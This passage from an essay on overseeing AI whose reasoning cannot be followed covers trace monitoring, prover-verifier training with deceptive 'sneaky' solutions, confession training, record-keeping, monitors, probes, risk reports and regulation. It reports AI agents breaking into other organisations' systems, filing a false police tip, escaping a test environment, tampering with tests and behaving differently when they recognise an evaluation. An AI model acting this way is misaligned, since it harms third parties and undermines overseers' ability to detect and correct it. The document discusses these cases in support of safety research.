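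Humphreys considers most computer simulations essentially opaque to people because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow in practice. He rejects the reply that people could do the work without computers in principle, because a weather forecast is useless if it arrives after the weather, and nobody could calculate for 1,400 years. This is a fair point about human speed and lifespan, but it leaves open whether the calculation contains an idea that people couldn't understand if somebody explained it.

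Nobody has shown that any thought is beyond every human forever. Nagel and Edward make the possibility coherent, Davidson's argument counts mainly against thought that nobody could interpret at all, and Deutsch's claim would rule out the rest if true. A real case would also be hard to confirm. If people had studied a machine's reasoning for a century without understanding it, they might have reached a permanent limit, or they might still understand it once someone found a good explanation.

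It is much easier to show that no human can follow a process in the time available. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) includes time in its definition of opacity, under which the person responsible for a decision can't survey the steps "in a timely manner". Whether a process is opaque in this sense depends on who is doing the work and when they need the answer. One engineer with a week may be unable to follow a model's case for a flood wall that a large team could understand in a year. Each member of that team would still rely on evidence that others held, because, as Hardwig (1985) writes in *Epistemic Dependence*, "intellect is too small and life too short".

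San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees. Humphreys accepts that it can also disappear, as it would if mathematicians found an exact formula for a problem that now needs a simulation. The formula would replace the simulation much as a rule about multiples of four replaces a billion labels.

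## What can oversight rest on when the reasoning cannot be followed?

A company may have to act on a model's answer long before anyone could follow how the model reached it. It can try to keep the reasoning readable, or train the model to write solutions that are easy to check. It can also check the model's results and actions without relying on its reasoning. It can keep full records in case something goes wrong later, and use other AI systems to read both the model's text and its activations. The leading developers already do most of these things to some degree.

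### Keeping traces readable

OpenAI relies mainly on not rewarding or penalizing the trace during training. Korbak and colleagues point out that the trace can then contain things that training would penalize in the answer. Suppose a sales agent plans to overcharge a customer. If it reveals the plan in a message, it loses reward and learns to stop revealing it. It loses no reward for writing the plan in its trace, so a monitor may find it there.

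Pachocki accepts that the rule doesn't cover everything. A model may never write down a bad tendency that it can act on without written reasoning. The rule lets OpenAI inspect only the extra ability that the model gains from written reasoning.

The rule also needs a clear boundary between reasoning and everything else the model writes. That boundary was simple in OpenAI's first reasoning model, which wrote a hidden trace and then an answer. An agent now might reason for a while, message a colleague, run a program and reply to another agent. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary. A clear boundary would still not resolve Pachocki's other two concerns, that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and that they can do more without writing.

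Keeping traces readable can also lower performance, as with DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language, or require extra compute, as when a small model has to write a lot to match a larger one. A company that rejects repeated layers gives up whatever efficiency they offer.

Companies may be unwilling to make these sacrifices if their rivals don't. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

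### Training models to write checkable solutions

In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to make solutions easier for a weaker reader to check. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, uses school arithmetic problems with known answers. The training repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
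2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled it.

For example, the problem might be to find the cost of 12 pens when three pens cost $2. A helpful solution divides the pens into four groups of three and gets $8. A sneaky one rounds the price of a pen up to 70 cents and gets $8.40. The verifier may accept the rounding at first, but it learns to reject the trick after training on more examples. Training then pushes the helpful prover to avoid steps that look like the trick.

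As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover had trained only against a small model. They also became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same training made the deceptive solutions more effective. Training for correct answers alone gave the highest accuracy but made solutions harder to check. The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much.

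The method needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are right. The argument it produces for an answer can also differ from the way the model found that answer. Such an argument is enough for a theorem, but an auditor of a hiring decision also needs to know whether the applicant's age had any influence, and a clear argument about qualifications can leave that out. Developers can't solve this by applying the method to the trace, because that would reward the model for writing traces that look convincing, which OpenAI's rule is supposed to prevent.

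Formal proofs take the idea further, because the checker is a program such as Lean, which is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof. For tasks without a formal check, OpenAI has tried training models to write a "confession" after answering, which is a separate report on whether they followed their instructions. Training rewards the report for honesty alone, so admitting a violation doesn't reduce the model's reward. But developers can reward honesty only in cases where they can find out the truth, and they have to hope that the model will also be honest in other cases.

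### Checking results and actions

Some results can be checked without an explanation from the model. A computer-checked proof is correct whether or not anyone reads the 130 billion tokens behind it, provided that it proves the intended theorem. Software tests provide weaker evidence because they cover only some situations and a model may tamper with them. The most important test of a 50-year flood plan is how well it works over those 50 years, which comes too late to help anyone choose a plan.

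Even a perfect check of the result doesn't detect harm done along the way. A team of agents could find a correct proof and also break into another company's computers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists other possible harms, such as deleted files, unauthorized payments and leaks of private data. It points out that agents act faster than their users can meaningfully review.

An action can also be ambiguous. An agent that copies a customer list might be making a backup or preparing to sell it, and its trace may be the only evidence of its purpose. OpenAI's monitors did much better with traces than with actions alone. A record of actions is still useful when the trace contains nothing relevant, because it includes the copying whether or not the model writes about it.

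### Keeping discarded branches and messages

To reconstruct how a parallel search reached a decision, an investigator needs the whole record, including the branches that the software stopped early. Suppose a system uses 16 branches to assess a job applicant, and three of them contain a warning that the system has misread her employment dates. The final summary may omit these warnings, but an investigator with the full record can find them and rerun the step that merges the branches to see whether they should have changed the result.

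The text of the Navier–Stokes search fits on an ordinary hard drive. At four characters per token, its 130 billion tokens take up about 520 gigabytes. Activations need much more space. If a model computed 5,000 numbers in each of 60 layers and stored each number in two bytes, every token would take 600,000 bytes, and the whole search would take 78 million gigabytes. Keeping the model and recomputing the activations when investigators need them is therefore more practical.

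Anthropic's experience shows why it helps to keep records even when nothing seems wrong. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company left out of that search a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. It discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

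Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Anthropic could not have run this search if it had kept only transcripts that looked suspicious at the time. The first scan could have missed serious incidents among the roughly 98% of transcripts that Claude never reviewed, and Claude could have missed some among the rest.

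Keeping records also has drawbacks. The records may contain users' private messages, so storing them for years increases the damage a leak could do. They also help only if investigators can find the relevant parts, which in the Hugging Face case took three people, a large budget and a lot of help from AI.

### Combining AI reviewers with activation readings

OpenAI already uses AI to review most of its own agents' work. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes a system that the company made public in March 2026. Within 30 minutes of the end of each coding session, GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record, including the traces, messages and tool use. The system covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and people see only the sessions it flags as problematic.

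Such a reviewer may be weaker than the model it monitors, especially when that model is new. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor does better with more time to reason, and that the extra time helps more when the monitor can read the trace. A developer can therefore make up for some of the difference in ability by giving the monitor more time, but this works less well if the traces become uninformative.

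Activations are a second source of evidence. Pachocki sees great value in combining the two sources, and proposes training monitors on a much larger scale and giving them direct access to the network's internals. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognize one thing in the activations, such as a request for dangerous information. Developers have begun to use probes in some products. Activation translators can reveal things nobody thought to train a probe for, but their output also includes made-up details.

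The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose a text reviewer and a probe each miss 20% of serious misconduct. Together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they fail on exactly the same cases. Their failures could easily overlap if developers built both tools from the same examples of misconduct, because both might miss misconduct unlike those examples.

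*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that oversight is no longer independent of what it checks if AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logging software that developers will use to oversee later AI systems. A flaw in one model could then affect the evidence about the next.

### How current oversight could weaken

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, examines how long these methods are likely to keep working. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. The report concludes that current methods depend on conditions that are likely to weaken unless developers act, and it identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could weaken. The table shows the main ones.

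| Source of evidence | Why it is useful now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Models do much of their complex reasoning in readable text | Further training, or designs that move the reasoning into activations |
| Actions | Some harmful actions are obvious | Tasks where the actions alone don't reveal a problem |
| Tests before release | Models have a limited ability to game them | Models recognize tests and behave differently in them |
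| Memory and messages | Agents store and exchange information as text | Memory stored as lists of numbers, or networks that keep learning after release |
| Activations | People can interpret some of the concepts inside the network | Training changes those concepts, so tools built for them stop working |
| Honesty training | Some models report their own misconduct | The habit may not carry over from training to real use |

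Several of these could happen together. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, warns that companies don't routinely measure many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

The experts disagreed about several questions, including whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning and whether monitoring a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm. If monitoring is enough, developers can rely more on safeguards while a model is in use; otherwise, they need stronger evidence before release that the model itself is safe. The experts also disagreed about tests that tempt a model to misbehave, since a model that recognizes such a test may resist the temptation for that reason.

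Taylor, the report's lead author, personally thinks developers can currently usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, or find a hidden goal that the model knows it has. They find it much harder to detect a flaw the model doesn't know about, such as a habit that appears only in rare circumstances. Asking the model to be honest won't reveal such a flaw, because the model is unaware of it.

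The report recommends that developers use several methods at once, and suggests that existing techniques could have prevented some past failures. It asks developers to track and forecast changes in the properties they rely on, so that a safety argument doesn't go out of date unnoticed. It also advises them to leave the most informative sources of evidence out of training, keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keep enough records to reproduce worrying behavior. It calls for research on newer methods that could replace those that fail.

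Most of these steps make sense even if the forecasts are too pessimistic. For example, leaving the trace out of training preserves an independent check on whether honesty training has worked. If a developer rewards both the model's confession and its trace for sounding honest, the two will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that the model is honest.

### When the safety argument rests on limited ability

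METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is a recent example of how this evidence fits together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) is low. Two of its claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

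METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

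An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited can be sound for the models it covers, but it gets weaker with each more capable model, sometimes quickly. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Astra's jump in reasoning without a trace makes this more than a theoretical concern.

The review also shows the limits of an outside audit. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. The company could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for a later assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found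 most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### Legal duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people in charge can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, override a decision and stop the system. A recruiter could do all of this without knowing how a model had compared two candidates, and the Act does not require anyone to follow a model's reasoning.

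The hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang suggests that the recruiter might not use them well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that some problems appear only across many decisions. A recruiter who reviews one rejection at a time may never notice that the system rejects older applicants more often. Fixing the problem may also require collecting new data or retraining the system, which the recruiter cannot do.

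The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and those that sign it send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked for an evaluation of how easily others can monitor a model. The Next Web notes that the code turns this evaluation into a filing with the regulator. The regulator can learn from a filing that monitoring has become harder, but the filing doesn't limit how hard it may become.

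American states also emphasize reporting. California's SB 53 requires leading developers to assess and report catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. But *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that state laws requiring incident reports don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep, so a company could report an incident on time and have no records for an investigator to examine.

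The EU does set a minimum of six months for keeping the automatic logs of high-risk systems. The rule doesn't apply to security tests like Anthropic's, but those tests suggest six months can be too short, because the fourth incident happened in January and Anthropic found it in August.

#### Who is responsible?

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. They cite several incidents from 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. In another, an Anthropic agent submitted a false tip to a real police department, and in a third, Google's Gemini got out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

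Responsibility often depends on what someone knew or intended. Courts treat a driver who hits a pedestrian by accident very differently from one who does it on purpose, even if the injury is the same. An AI agent can't be a defendant, but its trace can help establish what its developer should have known. If traces from earlier tests repeatedly contained plans to break into other systems, the developer would find it hard to call a later attack unforeseeable. The developer could make that defense more easily if nobody could read the traces.

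The law could avoid part of this problem by making companies pay for any harm their agents cause, regardless of what anyone knew. Victims could then win compensation without the trace. Investigators would still want the trace to learn why the agents attacked and whether they are likely to do it again.

### Slowdowns and mandatory safety standards

Pachocki wants limits on development as well as better monitoring. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling its models responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary.

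He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. Companies already have voluntary policies on when a model is safe enough to develop further, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He proposes turning these into widely mandated "safety bars" that a developer would have to meet before continuing. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

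OpenAI's own plans make this harder. Pachocki writes that the company is directing its research toward self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doesn't think the field as a whole should speed up this research in the short term. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki's appeal appeared at about the same time as a company post on how AI is speeding up its research. The appeal may still be sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do it alone. That is an argument for rules that bind its competitors too.

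A mandatory standard would also need a reliable measurement. It might require a monitor to catch 95% of known misconduct in a set of tests. But Apollo Research (2026) warns that models may behave well because they recognize a test, and that more capable models make this harder to detect. A model that has learned to pass today's tests could therefore meet a standard based on them. Apollo argues for giving evaluators access to the model's internals. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after release are still nascent.

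### The case against limits

Limits could delay or prevent useful work. A model that reasons mostly in its activations might design a better drug or find a security flaw sooner than one that has to write everything down. If its results are easy to check, a rule requiring readable reasoning would lose that benefit for little extra safety. Pachocki considers the need for defense the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Criminals and hostile agents will also have powerful AI, and defenders may need better models to secure hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. He adds that the need for defense must not become an excuse for recklessness.

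If Kambhampati and colleagues are right to doubt that traces record a model's reasoning, a law that preserved readable traces might mostly preserve text that makes people feel informed. OpenAI's monitoring tests weaken this objection, since they suggest that a trace can be useful evidence without being a full explanation.

Institutions also rely on people whose thinking they can't inspect. A hospital, for example, checks a surgeon's training, compares her patients' results with those of other surgeons' patients, investigates complaints and can take away her right to operate. Her explanation of a decision may leave out influences she isn't aware of. On this view, companies should oversee AI in the same way, by checking its record and results, and it would be unreasonable to ban a model for being as opaque as a person.

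The comparison supports checking results and keeping records, but it assumes that oversight would work as well for AI as it does for people. An argument from Google DeepMind similarly relied on AI systems inside the company being supervised at least as well as human employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges this assumption because companies have economic reasons to supervise AI less, reviewers are unlikely to keep up with its output, and people tend to relax as they come to trust it. Ordinary supervision has also failed to prevent serious harm by people in powerful organizations.

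AI agents also differ from surgeons in scale. A surgeon operates on one patient at a time, and if she has a hidden flaw, most of her colleagues probably don't share it. Ten thousand agents running the same model may all have the same flaw, and they can act on it before anyone has reviewed the first case.
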